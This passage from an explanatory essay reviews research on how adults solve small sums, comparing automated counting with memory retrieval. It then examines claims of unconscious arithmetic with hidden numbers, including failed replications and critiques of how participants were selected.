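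Adults also took longer as the smaller number increased, but only by about 20 milliseconds per unit. People recite a list silently at about 125 milliseconds an item, so 20 milliseconds seemed much too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman proposed that adults nearly always retrieve the answer from memory, and count as children do on the roughly 5 per cent of trials when retrieval fails. Counting at 400 milliseconds a step on one trial in 20 would raise the average time by 20 milliseconds a step, which matches what they found.

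### Why remembering might take longer for larger sums

Psychologists call this increase the problem-size effect, and nearly every study of mental arithmetic finds it. It is hard to explain if adults retrieve the answers, because looking up 4 + 3 in a printed table takes no longer than looking up 2 + 1. Later evidence also weakened Groen and Parkman's explanation. In 1996 LeFevre and colleagues asked adults how they had solved each sum. The adults reported retrieval for more than 80 per cent of the small sums, but their times rose with the size of the numbers even on the sums they said they had retrieved.

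However, human memory may not work like a printed table. Children practise small sums more often, which could leave stronger memories of them. They also make more mistakes on larger sums, and the wrong answers might stay in memory and compete with the right one. Other psychologists proposed that people search a mental table outwards from 0 + 0, so they take longer to reach larger sums. Any of these could produce a problem-size effect without counting.

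In *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) doubted that such explanations work for the smallest sums. They analysed how long 91 French students took to add numbers from 1 to 4. On average, the students took 673 milliseconds for 2 + 1, 713 for 2 + 3 and 768 for 2 + 4. All three sums are extremely familiar to an educated adult. People recognise a word that occurs 3,000 times per million words only about 15 milliseconds faster than one that occurs 60 times, so differences in practice seem too small to explain the 95-millisecond gap between 2 + 1 and 2 + 4.

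### The automated counting theory

Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested that the students were counting after all. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, describe how such a count might work for 3 + 2:

1. The adult's mind represents the 3 as three separate items, rather like three dots, which attention can hold together.
2. It goes through the items in turn and fetches the next number for each from the memorised counting sequence: 1, 2, 3.
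3. Attention moves on to the 2, which the mind represents as two items.
4. The sequence continues with 4 and 5.
5. No items are left, so the last number becomes the answer.

Each step takes about 45 milliseconds, so the whole count takes about 225 milliseconds, and the woman is aware only of the result. She presumably spends the rest of her response time reading the digits and saying "five".

This is faster than anyone can count silently, but other mental processes seem to run at a similar speed. When people memorise a short list of digits and then say whether a certain digit was in it, each extra digit in the list adds about 40 milliseconds to their response time. When they say how many dots they see, each extra dot up to four adds between 25 and 60 milliseconds.

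The theory applies only to numbers up to four, because attention can hold only about four items at once. It covers 4 + 3, since the four items are no longer needed once the count reaches 4. It doesn't cover sums like 6 + 2, where Uittenhove and her colleagues accept that adults mostly remember the answer. They think practice can speed up a child's slow counting without memory ever replacing it.

### Ninety students and 81 sums

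To test this, Uittenhove and colleagues had 90 students in Geneva answer all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 aloud, six times each. They corrected the response times for differences in how quickly the equipment detected each spoken answer. Asking people how they solve sums can change how they solve them, so the students described their methods only in a second session a week later, when they went through the sums once more.

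Fifty-one students said they retrieved from memory the answer to every sum of two different numbers from 1 to 4, and to nearly all the other sums up to 10. This table shows how much longer they took to answer for each increase of 1 in the total, and includes only the sums they said they retrieved.

| Kind of sum | Example | Extra time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers, both 4 or less | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
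| 1 and a number above 4 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums up to 10 with a number above 4 | 5 + 3 | −5 ms |
| Doubles up to 5 + 5 | 3 + 3 | 8 ms |

Times for the smallest sums rose in an almost straight line, whichever of the two numbers increased, but times for sums like 5 + 3 did not rise. Groen and Parkman's proposal that people occasionally count slowly can't easily explain this, because people should fall back on counting at least as often for 5 + 3 as for 3 + 2.

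The researchers also measured working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while doing something else. On the smallest sums, the third of these students with the lowest scores took 70 milliseconds longer for each additional unit, compared with 29 milliseconds for the third with the highest scores. If people with less working memory take a little longer over each step, the difference between the groups should grow with the number of steps, as it did here. It did not grow this way for the other kinds of sum.

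### Competition between memories

*"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition* (2017), by Chen and Campbell, defends retrieval. Its main reply is a computer model that Campbell published in 1995. In this model, seeing 3 + 2 partly activates many memorised sums at once, especially those that share a number with it, such as 3 + 4, and those with similar answers. The active sums inhibit one another over repeated cycles until one becomes active enough to supply the answer.

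Larger sums take more cycles because the model treats larger numbers as more alike. It calculates the similarity of two numbers as

log [L / (L − S)],

where L is the larger number and S the smaller. With natural logarithms, 3 and 4 have a similarity of about 1.4, and 8 and 9 have a similarity of about 2.2. A sum with the answer 9 therefore faces stronger competition from its neighbours than a sum with the answer 4.

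The number of cycles the model needed for the 12 smallest sums correlated at 0.96 with the Geneva students' times (a perfect match would give 1). So a steady rise in response times doesn't have to come from counting. But this isn't strong evidence for the model, because the total of the two numbers alone correlates at about 0.95 with the times. Almost any theory in which larger totals take longer will fit these 12 sums well.

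Chen and Campbell find other problems with the counting theory. The count has five steps for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but the students were 48 milliseconds faster on 1 + 4. It is also odd that counting from 1 would become automatic, because most children abandon it for the quicker method of counting on from the larger number.

Their criticism of the strategy reports is only partly convincing. The students had practised every sum six times before they described their methods. Some may have counted slowly and deliberately at first and learned the answers along the way, in which case the data on "retrieved" sums would include slow counting. But for sums of 7, the trials on which students reported a slower method took only about 250 milliseconds longer than the others. If a fifth of the supposedly retrieved trials were really slow ones, they would add about 50 milliseconds to the average. The students'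 times rose from 720 milliseconds for 2 + 1 to just over 900 for 3 + 4, so mislabelled trials probably explain only a small part of the increase.

The best evidence for retrieval comes from practice. Someone who practises a procedure should get faster at every problem that uses it. If people count to solve both 4 + 3 and 3 + 2, practising the first should help with the second. Campbell and his colleagues have tested this repeatedly and found no benefit. People do get faster at a sum like 5 + 1 when they repeat it, so they still have room to improve. Practice on some sums with 0, such as 0 + 3, also speeds up others, such as 0 + 8, presumably because people apply one rule to all of them.

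A defender of counting could answer that adults have practised the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 so often that a few more sums make no difference, and that repeating 5 + 1 only makes it easier to recognise. This is possible but needs evidence. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) don't discuss practice in their reply to Chen and Campbell, *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*.

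### Is there a boundary at four?

Most of the rejoinder is about whether adults treat numbers up to four differently from larger ones. Chen and Campbell plotted the sums containing a 1 separately. For the other sums, response times rose steadily as the total went from 5 to 8, and the trend did not change when one of the numbers went above four. Times fell only at totals of 9 and 10. Chen and Campbell think that people know sums to 10 unusually well, and that sums to 9 may benefit from being close to 10.

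Thevenot and Barrouillet object that the boundary disappears only if one leaves out both sums to 9 and sums to 10. The Geneva students were no faster on sums to 10 than on sums to 9. If being close to 10 helped with 9, it should also help with 11, but sums to 11 took roughly 300 milliseconds longer than sums to 10. This last argument is weak, since people often solve sums above 10 by breaking them up, but the others seem fair. Campbell's model also predicts that times should rise for sums like 5 + 3, but in these data they did not.

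More recent data make the boundary look less certain. In *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023), Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo, Thevenot and colleagues tested 128 people, from eight-year-olds to adults. With doubles and sums to 10 excluded, adults who answered aloud took 59 milliseconds longer per unit when both numbers were four or less, and 67 milliseconds longer when one was larger.

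Part of the second figure, 67 milliseconds per unit, may come from the mixture of sums. Among the sums with a number above four, every sum that totals 6 includes a 1, but only a quarter of those that total 9 do. In the Geneva data, sums with a 1 were about 110 milliseconds faster than the others. That difference would produce a rise of about 27 milliseconds per unit even if size had no effect of its own, which leaves more than half of the 67 unexplained.

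Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, also found no boundary. They gave single-digit sums to 61 first and sixth graders. Doubles showed a problem-size effect in first grade but not in sixth, as one would expect if children go from counting to remembering. Other sums showed the effect in both grades. Andras and Macizo think this contradicts the automated counting theory, which proposes different processes for 3 + 2 and 5 + 3, and better fits retrieval models like Campbell's. The results do count against a boundary at four, but they show less clearly that the older children were retrieving answers, because a 12-year-old who still counted slowly on some of the larger sums would also show a problem-size effect.

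An earlier study of 42 ten-year-olds, *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition*, came to the opposite conclusion. It found signs that children at every skill level counted when adding numbers from 2 to 4, and that better pupils just counted faster.

### Looking for counting in the brain

To go beyond response times, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues scanned people's brains while they added. In young children, many of whom still count, some brain areas respond more strongly to larger sums. If people switch to memory as they grow up, this difference should disappear. If they come to count automatically, it should remain, but only when the numbers being added are four or less.

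In the eight- and nine-year-olds, activity rose with the total in three areas, including part of the intraparietal sulcus, a fold towards the back of the brain that is important for dealing with numbers. In older children and adults, activity in these areas still rose with the total for sums like 3 + 2, but did not clearly rise for sums like 5 + 3. Their response times, however, rose for both kinds of sum. This is a point in favour of the counting theory, because a single retrieval process would not obviously produce such a difference in the brain.

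The evidence is modest, though. When the researchers compared the two kinds of sum directly in adults, the difference was statistically significant in the intraparietal sulcus but not in the other two areas. People also solve sums like 5 + 3 in different ways, which could hide a pattern. And the intraparietal sulcus may respond to the size of the numbers, whatever the person does with them.

### Showing the plus sign first

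In 2012 Fayol and Thevenot showed adults with good arithmetic the sign of a calculation 150 milliseconds before the numbers. The adults answered additions and subtractions faster than when everything appeared together, but not multiplications. Seeing a plus sign can't help anyone retrieve the answer to 3 + 2 before the 3 and the 2 appear. Fayol and Thevenot concluded that the sign prepares a general procedure for adding, while people remember their multiplication tables.

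The contrast with multiplication is less certain than it looked. The 18 people in one of their experiments showed no statistically significant benefit for multiplication, but the experiment could have been too small to detect one. A Bayes factor can help to separate these possibilities by comparing how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one. *Approximating Bayes factors from minimal ANOVA summaries* (2017) calculates a Bayes factor of 1.76 in favour of no effect, which is weak evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of about 64 per cent (1.76/2.76). A further reanalysis, *Operator preview effects in multiplication*, got values below 2.3 with each of two methods. The benefit for addition is better supported, since *Computing analytic Bayes factors from summary statistics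 in repeated-measures designs* (2022) finds substantial evidence for it.

Chen and Campbell then tested 144 Chinese and Canadian adults and found that seeing the sign early also helped with multiplication. It helped with doubles like 3 + 3 too, whose answers both sides think people remember, so this benefit isn't a reliable test for counting. An early sign may help for some more general reason, such as leaving less to read once the numbers appear.

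### Adding letters

Adults already know what 3 + 2 is, so researchers who want to watch them learn addition can give them problems like D + 3 instead. At first, adults have to count through the alphabet to find the answer, G. Using letters lets researchers compress years of practice into a few weeks.

In 1991 Logan and Klapp trained adults for 12 days to judge whether equations like A + 5 = F were true. On the first day, response time rose by 486 milliseconds for each increase of one in the number being added. By the end, it rose by only 45 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that people had stopped counting and started remembering the answers.

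*Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval* reanalyses this kind of result and finds that problems with the largest number distort it. People in Logan and Klapp's experiment ended up faster at adding 5 than at adding 4, which flattened the average rise in solution times. In later experiments, times still rose with the number added when the researchers left out the largest one. In *Automatization through Practice* (Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot, 2021), only 6 of 19 participants in one experiment and 7 of 21 in another had the advantage for the largest number. So even after long practice, most people may have memorised few of the answers.

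Another supposed sign of the switch to memory is disputed. Someone who checks equations by counting could reject A + 5 = E on reaching E, but would have to count all the way to F to reject A + 5 = G. Early in training, people rejected equations like the first faster than equations like the second. Later they did not, and the psychologist Jane Zbrodoff took this to mean that they had stopped counting. Dewi and colleagues trained 19 adults and argue that the early advantage had little to do with counting. For example, people can see without counting that G + 3 = H is false, because H comes immediately after G. If Dewi and colleagues are right, the loss of that advantage is not evidence of a switch to memory.

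Zbrodoff also has better evidence for retrieval. In another experiment, she varied how much people practised each problem and how much the problems overlapped. For example, M + 2, M + 3 and M + 4 share a letter, while A + 2, D + 3 and H + 4 do not. A problem-size effect appeared only when the problems overlapped and some were practised more than others. Competing memories would explain this better than counting, which takes the same number of steps whether or not the problems share a letter.

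People may well both remember answers and count without noticing. In *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026), a simulated learner uses either counting or retrieval, depending on which has the shorter predicted time. Every answer strengthens a memory, and every count speeds up the steps it used. When tested on data from adults who practised alphabet arithmetic for three weeks, the model reproduced the finding that people memorise larger problems first. This makes sense, because the longer the count, the easier it is for retrieval to be faster. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and Prado (2023) report that children also seem to start retrieving answers to the largest problems first, and describe the two methods as competing in a race.

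The model also reproduced an effect of practising different letters. Some adults learned problems starting from neighbouring letters (A, B, C), and others from every second letter (A, C, E). The second group relied more on retrieval because they got less practice at moving from each letter to the next. By the end of training, neither counting nor retrieval had taken over completely. If ordinary addition works the same way, whether an adult counts or remembers may depend on the sum and on the person's history with it.

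This could affect how schools teach addition. *MA+3* (2025), a Université Grenoble Alpes research project on how people learn to add, is meant to find out whether teachers should promote fast counting or memorising the answers.

### What "I just knew it" reports

The Geneva students said that they retrieved their answers, and their instructions described retrieval as remembering an answer "that comes spontaneously to your mind". If the automated counting theory is right, the answer does come to mind spontaneously, after a count that the students don't notice. They would then have described their experience correctly but been wrong about how they got the answer.

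In their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that this is common. In one of their studies, shoppers inspected four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their own judgements by relying on a theory about what is likely to cause them, rather than by observing the actual cause. For 3 + 2, the theory would be that an answer that arrives immediately and without effort must come from memory.

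Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they attend to during a task if they report it then or immediately afterwards. People are much less accurate when they have to explain why they did something, or describe something they never paid attention to.

Ericsson and Simon's view fits the larger sums quite well. Someone who solves 9 + 3 by adding 1 to make 10 and then adding 2 has the 10 in mind for a moment and can mention it. In the Geneva data, when students said they had solved such sums by counting, they took longer when the smaller number was bigger. When they said they had broken a sum up, they were faster if the two numbers were far apart, as with 9 + 3, where the smaller number is easy to split. Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol (2007), in *Retrieval or non-retrieval strategies in mental addition*, checked people's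 methods without using reports or response times, by testing how well they recognised the numbers they had just added. The results agreed with earlier self-reports that adults often don't retrieve the answers to sums of medium-sized numbers, although highly skilled people did retrieve them.

But Ericsson and Simon would not expect a person to report the steps of an automatic count if those steps never got her attention. "I retrieved it" also classifies the process, whereas "I got to 10 and added 2" mentions something that was in her mind. So although a report of steps is fairly good evidence that they took place, a report of no steps is poor evidence that none occurred.

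The ball catchers who were wrong about their own gaze are harder for Ericsson and Simon to explain, because the catchers reported it right after each throw. Perhaps choosing from a list of descriptions made them classify their experience instead of just reporting it.

### One retrieval or five

Even if the woman did remember that 3 + 2 is 5, much happened that she didn't notice. In Campbell's model, retrieving the answer to one of the smallest sums takes between about 24 and 34 cycles of activation and inhibition, and nobody reports those either. Counting also consists largely of retrieval, since each step fetches the next number from memory. Uittenhove and colleagues point out that signs of activity in the brain's memory systems during addition therefore don't show that it is retrieving the *answer*.

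Both sides, then, propose that an unconscious procedure leads from 3 and 2 to 5, but they disagree about which one. Chen and Campbell say that accepting the counting theory would support the idea that step-by-step thinking using working memory can become automatic and run outside awareness. Many people who readily accept that memory works unconsciously would find this more surprising.

To settle the question, researchers would need to see what happens between the problem and the answer. A count passes through 4 before reaching 5, whereas in Campbell's model several neighbouring sums are active at once. The brain scans of Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and her colleagues could not show which happened, because the scanner took one image every two seconds and adults typically answered in little more than half a second.

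In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* (2017), Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues had 30 adults answer sums by sliding a finger to the right place on a line from 0 to 10. The finger first headed for the larger of the two numbers, even when that number came second, and then turned gradually towards the answer. When people added numbers to 5, the turn came about 52 milliseconds later for each extra unit they added.

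Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues take this as evidence that people start at the larger number and move along a mental number line step by step. If they are right, adults do something like what first graders do, only much faster, rather than counting from 1 as Uittenhove and colleagues describe. But a line on the screen may encourage people to think of numbers as places on a line. Someone retrieving the answer from memory might also head for the larger number as a first guess, then turn toward the answer later when the sum is larger because larger sums take longer to remember.

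## Sums that are shown but not seen: arithmetic without awareness of the numbers

The students who added 3 and 2 could see both numbers, even if they didn't notice how they reached the answer. Other psychologists have tried to hide the numbers. If a person's behaviour depends on the answer to a sum she never saw, she can't have worked it out consciously, and researchers don't have to rely on her account of how she did it. But this is a harder test, because she has to do the arithmetic on numbers she isn't aware of.

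### Hiding the numbers

Masking is one way to hide a digit. The digit appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and other characters, such as a row of hash signs, appear in the same place just before and after it. People then often report seeing only the hash signs. Masking is reliable, but Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, point out that the hidden item can appear only very briefly. That might not be long enough to start a calculation with several steps.

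Continuous flash suppression hides things for longer. Mirrors show one eye the sum and the other eye patterns that change about ten times a second. According to *Sustained invisibility through crowding and continuous flash suppression* (Faivre, Berthet and Kouider, 2014), the changing patterns make the other eye's picture impossible to detect. The picture can stay hidden for a second or more before the person sees it.

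People can't be expected to report the answer to a sum they haven't consciously seen, so experimenters look for priming, an effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. After the hidden sum, a visible number appears and the person reads it aloud. If she has unconsciously worked out that the answer is 2, she should be slightly quicker to say "two" than "three".

Single hidden digits seem to have effects of this kind. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* describes experiments in which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues asked people whether a visible number was larger or smaller than 5. People answered faster if a hidden number shown just before the visible one was on the same side of 5. This happened whether the numbers were digits or words, so the effect can't have come only from their shapes.

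It is harder to show that people were completely unaware of the hidden number. Researchers usually report that people could not guess it better than chance, although it affected their response times. But an average over many trials can reveal an effect that is much too small to improve anyone's individual guesses. In *Number processing outside awareness?*, Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) found that response times were no more sensitive to the hidden number than guesses were.

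### "9 − 3 − 4 ="

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, made a much stronger claim, that people can solve a sum with several steps without seeing it. They used continuous flash suppression to hide equations such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for 1.7 or 2 seconds. Half a second later, a number appeared to both eyes and the person read it aloud. It was either the right answer, 2, or a wrong one, but never a number from the equation or a partial result such as 6 (9 − 3), so registering the digits or doing only the first step would not have given the right answer.

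After subtractions, people read the right answer about 15 milliseconds faster than a wrong one. After additions, there was no reliable difference, which was odd because people find additions easier. Sklar and colleagues wondered whether people had solved the additions too early and the answers had faded, so they repeated the experiment, showing the hidden equations for only 1 or 1.3 seconds. They again found an effect for subtraction but not for addition.

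In a later experiment, Sklar and colleagues hid simpler sums, such as "8 + 7 =", and then asked people whether a visible equation, such as "9 + 6 = 15", was correct. People made mistakes on 3.2 per cent of trials when the hidden sum had the same answer as the visible one, and on 4.4 per cent when it had a different answer. They concluded that unconscious processes can perform a sequence of rule-based operations on abstract symbols, which most psychologists had thought required consciousness.

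The unconscious arithmetic would have to be fast. People in a pilot study who could see the subtractions took about 2.2 seconds on average to solve them, and that average includes easier subtractions with only two numbers. In the second experiment, the number to be read aloud appeared 1.5 to 1.8 seconds after the hidden equation did. Someone who had the answer by then was working at least about as fast as people who could see the equation.

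### Choosing the people who saw nothing

Flash suppression works better on some people than on others, so Sklar and colleagues had to find out who had seen the equations. After the first experiment, they told people about the hidden equations and showed them 64 more. For each equation, people had to say whether the first digit was odd or even. Someone who saw nothing should be right about half the time. Of 42 people, 21 did significantly better than that, and another four said they had seen something. Sklar and colleagues excluded all 25 and analysed the other 17. In the second experiment, they excluded 35 of 65.

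Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argues that keeping only people who score low on an awareness test can create the appearance of unconscious arithmetic where there is none. Scores depend partly on luck, so the low scorers include some people who saw something but were unlucky on the test. These people are likely to do better if they take it again, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

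Suppose 60 people take part. Half see nothing, so they would average 50 per cent on the awareness test, and the hidden sums have no effect on them. The other half glimpse the sums, would average 60 per cent, and read the right answer 20 milliseconds faster. Luck lowers a third of the awareness scores in each group by 10 points, raises a third by 10 points and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Score on the test | People who see nothing | People who glimpse the sums |
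|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 0 | 10 |

If a researcher keeps only the people who score 50 per cent or less, 30 remain. Their average score is about 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, yet they read the right answer 6.7 milliseconds faster on average. The whole speed advantage comes from the ten who glimpsed the sums, though it looks as if people who saw nothing had solved them. If all 30 took the test again, their average score would rise to about 53 per cent.

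Shanks found this kind of rise in real data from a different task, in which people learned where to look for a target on a screen. Of the fourteen people who scored no better than chance on the first half of an awareness test, nine did better on the second half and only two did worse.

The problem could have been serious in the experiment with "9 − 3 − 4 =". On the odd-or-even test, 34 of the 42 people scored above 50 per cent, and the average was 65. Someone could score about 60 per cent and still count as unaware, because that isn't significantly better than guessing. Ten of the 17 people who counted as unaware had scored above 50 per cent. Shanks also simulated 200 people whose priming and test scores both depended on how much of the equation they had taken in, so that anyone who took in none of it could not show priming. The simulated people who counted as unaware still responded about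 11 milliseconds faster to the right answer.

One detail doesn't fit Shanks's explanation. If the effect came from people who had seen something, the 17 who remained should have shown less priming than the whole group of 42, but they showed more (15 milliseconds compared with 11). Shanks points this out himself, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. His argument shows that the experiment is not good evidence for unconscious arithmetic, but it doesn't show that none took place.

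The addition experiment has a similar problem, involving mistakes instead of awareness. Sklar and colleagues excluded 12 people who had made no mistakes when the hidden and visible answers differed, because they could not have done better when the answers matched. But some people make no mistakes in one condition by luck. Suppose everyone had a 3.2 per cent chance of a mistake on every trial, whatever the hidden sum was. About a fifth of them would make no mistakes in the 48 trials with different answers. Excluding these people would raise the average for those trials to about 4 per cent, most of the way to the 4.4 per cent that Sklar and colleagues found.

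### Three results from 94 people

The psychologists Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data from Sklar's group. Moors told Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* that the evidence was much weaker than they had thought. They could reproduce the published figures, but those figures did not account for people reading some numbers aloud faster than others. When they allowed for this, the subtraction data only slightly favoured an effect, and the subtraction and addition data together slightly favoured no effect.

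They also looked for a pattern typical of number priming, in which a hidden 2 helps people more with a visible 3 than with a visible 8 because 2 and 3 are close together. Response times showed no such pattern. This counts against the idea that people had a representation of the answer, though a study with so few people could easily miss a small effect.

Another of their tests seems less fair. They tried to tell from each response time whether the visible number had been the right answer, and succeeded only 51 to 53 per cent of the time. But if response times typically vary by 100 milliseconds, nobody could do better than about 53 per cent, even with a real effect of 15 milliseconds. So this test shows that the effect was small, which the averages had already shown.

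Andrew Karpinski and two colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 people, hiding the equations for 1.3 seconds. Their first report, *Unconscious arithmetic processing*, found an effect for addition but not for subtraction, the opposite of the original result. Moors and Hesselmann looked at the data and noticed that the team had left extremely slow responses out of the totals but still counted them when dividing to get the averages. With this mistake corrected, there was no effect for addition or subtraction. Karpinski took full responsibility and retracted the paper.

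The team then published a revised version, *A direct replication* (Karpinski, Briggs and Yale, 2019), which reports weak evidence for unconscious *subtraction*. FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, counts this as a success. But successive analyses of the same 94-person experiment have now supported addition alone, then neither, then subtraction alone. The first result came from a plain mistake. The other two suggest that any effect is so small that whether it appears depends on the analysis.

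### An unseen instruction to add

Also in 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller used easier sums than Sklar and colleagues, but they also hid the instruction to add. In their third experiment, which had 32 people, a masked word gave the instruction either to add or to "represent". Two masked digits followed, such as 2 and 3, and more than a second later a visible number or letter appeared. People only had to say whether it was a number. They recognised 5 as a number faster when it was the sum of the hidden digits, but only if the hidden instruction was to add.

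To produce this result, something in them would have to read the instruction, remember it, apply it to the digits, add them, and keep the answer for over a second. It would also have to change what it did from one trial to the next.

The test was a fairly weak check for awareness. People had to guess which pair of digits from 1 to 5 had appeared, so someone who saw one digit clearly could still easily get the pair wrong and seem unaware. People also weren't asked about the hidden word.

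Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, tried to replicate this experiment. They published their plan, and a journal reviewed it, before they collected any data. Their first experiment used the words "add" and "feel" and had three times as many trials as Ric and Muller's. They adjusted the contrast for each person so that the words and digits were as strong as possible without being visible. After each trial, participants rated how much they had seen. Later, participants chose between two words or two pairs of digits, which is a more sensitive test of awareness.

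They had to test 269 people to get the 126 they had planned to analyse. They excluded 74 people who did better than chance on at least one awareness test and 87 who had too few usable trials. Some people were excluded for more than one reason. Among those who remained, the hidden digits had no detectable effect on response times, whatever the instruction. The data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

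Tal and Mudrik excluded more than half of their participants. This kind of selection tends to produce false effects, so it would be a serious weakness, for the reasons Shanks gives, if they had found unconscious addition. But they found no effect, and the result was the same when they excluded people only for doing too well on the awareness tests, which left 195 participants.

Rating awareness after every trial might have distracted people from the hidden words and digits, so Tal and Mudrik ran a second experiment without the ratings or the contrast adjustment, as Ric and Muller had done. They tested 154 people and analysed 126, excluding only those who said afterwards that they had seen something or guessed the purpose. The hiding worked less well than before. On trials where people said they saw nothing, they still chose the right word 58 per cent of the time and the right digits 53 per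 cent of the time. If a little awareness helps people to add, this should have made an effect easier to find, but there was still none. The combined data from both experiments favoured no effect by about eight to one.

This is good evidence that the original result was a false positive. It is less clear whether people failed to read the word, connect it with the digits, add the digits, or keep the answer until the visible number appeared. Tal and Mudrik therefore conclude only that unconscious arithmetic, or following an unseen instruction, or both, may be impossible when masks hide the stimuli.

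### One step but not two

Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene (2009) had earlier tried to separate some of these steps. As Tal and Mudrik describe the experiment, people had to add 2 to a digit or subtract 2 from it, and then compare the result with 5. Someone told to add 2 to a hidden 4 would have to get 6 and then judge that 6 is larger than 5. Sackur and Dehaene found that people could do a single simple operation on a digit they hadn't seen, but couldn't use the result in a second operation.

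If this is right, "9 − 3 − 4 =" should be impossible to solve without seeing it, because the second subtraction starts from the 6 produced by the first. Solving "2 × 3 =" might still be possible, if the person only has to retrieve a familiar fact.

The global neuronal workspace theory, which Dehaene helped to develop, offers one explanation for the limit. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and separately. When information becomes conscious, a network of neurons with long connections makes it available to all of them. If so, an unseen 4 could reach a process that adds 2, but the resulting 6 would not reach the process that compares numbers with 5.

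The limit could also be narrower. If the automated counting theory is right, people add a visible 3 and 2 through a sequence of unconscious steps, although it is very well practised and always runs in the same order. Sackur and Dehaene's result would then apply only to unseen numbers, or to steps that people have to combine in a new way.

### "Yes It Can"

Ran Hassin, the senior member of Sklar's group, rejects the idea of such a limit. In his 2013 paper *Yes It Can*, he argued that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious processes can. He means that the basic abilities used in calculation, such as holding information in mind, pursuing a goal and drawing an inference, don't require consciousness. He doesn't claim that anyone can do any calculation unconsciously.

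He gives two general reasons to expect this. Conscious thought can deal with very little at a time, so it would be surprising if it did all the difficult work. Human consciousness in its present form may also have evolved fairly recently, so older processes would have had to work without it. These are reasons to take the idea seriously, but they don't show whether any particular function works unconsciously. Consciousness, if it did evolve recently, might have made new kinds of thinking possible.

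Hesselmann and Moors complain that Hassin's survey left out failed replications and disputes about methods. They also doubt that flash suppression is a good test of his claim, because the changing patterns greatly reduce the brain's response to the hidden picture at an early stage of vision. Only a loose collection of simple features may remain, and having two seconds to process them instead of a fiftieth of a second may not help anyone recognise a 9 and subtract 3 from it.

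Goldstein and Hassin (2017), in a paper also called *Definitely maybe*, reply that such experiments cover only a small part of what goes on unconsciously. They suggest that far more of it involves things people can see. They compare studying the unconscious only with hidden stimuli to studying human memory only by asking people to memorise lists.

They also say that partial awareness of a stimulus doesn't make everything that follows conscious. Someone who notices that a word is in blue ink hasn't necessarily read the word, and someone who can tell that the first digit of an equation is odd hasn't necessarily solved the equation consciously. This is a reasonable answer to Shanks, but people who glimpsed some of the digits might also have consciously worked something out from them. The experiment can't rule this out, even though that was the main reason for hiding the equation.

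Their most important point is that if people can't add two digits they are unaware of, it doesn't follow that addition requires awareness, because whatever hides the digits also changes other things. For a long time, researchers could hide stimuli only by showing them very briefly, so they may have blamed a lack of awareness for failures that were due to a lack of time.

This applies to Tal and Mudrik, who showed their digits for only 20 milliseconds. It is less useful for defending Sklar and colleagues, who hid their equations for a second or more. The best attempt to repeat their experiment at those durations found a weak effect at most.

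### Too weak to see, too weak to add

The masks or patterns that keep a person from seeing a digit also weaken the signal that any unconscious process would have to use. If people fail to add digits they can't see, the weak signal may be the reason, so the failure alone doesn't show that addition requires awareness. Similarly, the toy marble adder would give the wrong total if the marbles were too light to tip its rocker, even though it doesn't need to be aware of marbles to add them.

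Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, describe the same difficulty. Researchers have to make sure that people are unaware of a stimulus, but still present it strongly enough to have a measurable effect. The paper's 32 contributors, who include Shanks, Hesselmann, Tal and Mudrik, hold different theories of consciousness. They agreed on ten recommendations for designing, analysing and reporting such experiments, each supported by at least two-thirds of the group, but could not agree on nine other issues. They say that no method is perfect. For example, asking people more questions about what they saw gives a better measure of awareness but may distract them from the task.

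For these experiments, Stockart and colleagues count processing as unconscious if some feature of a stimulus affects a person who can't report having perceived that feature. They exclude cases where the person sees the stimulus but doesn't notice its effect.

The evidence makes it doubtful that people can follow changing instructions, or do arithmetic in several steps, with numbers they are unaware of. Even if they definitely cannot, seeing could still involve computation. The people who judged the height of a bar by sight and touch could see and feel the bar, and were unaware only of how the two senses combined. The experiments with hidden numbers don't test whether that combining was a computation.
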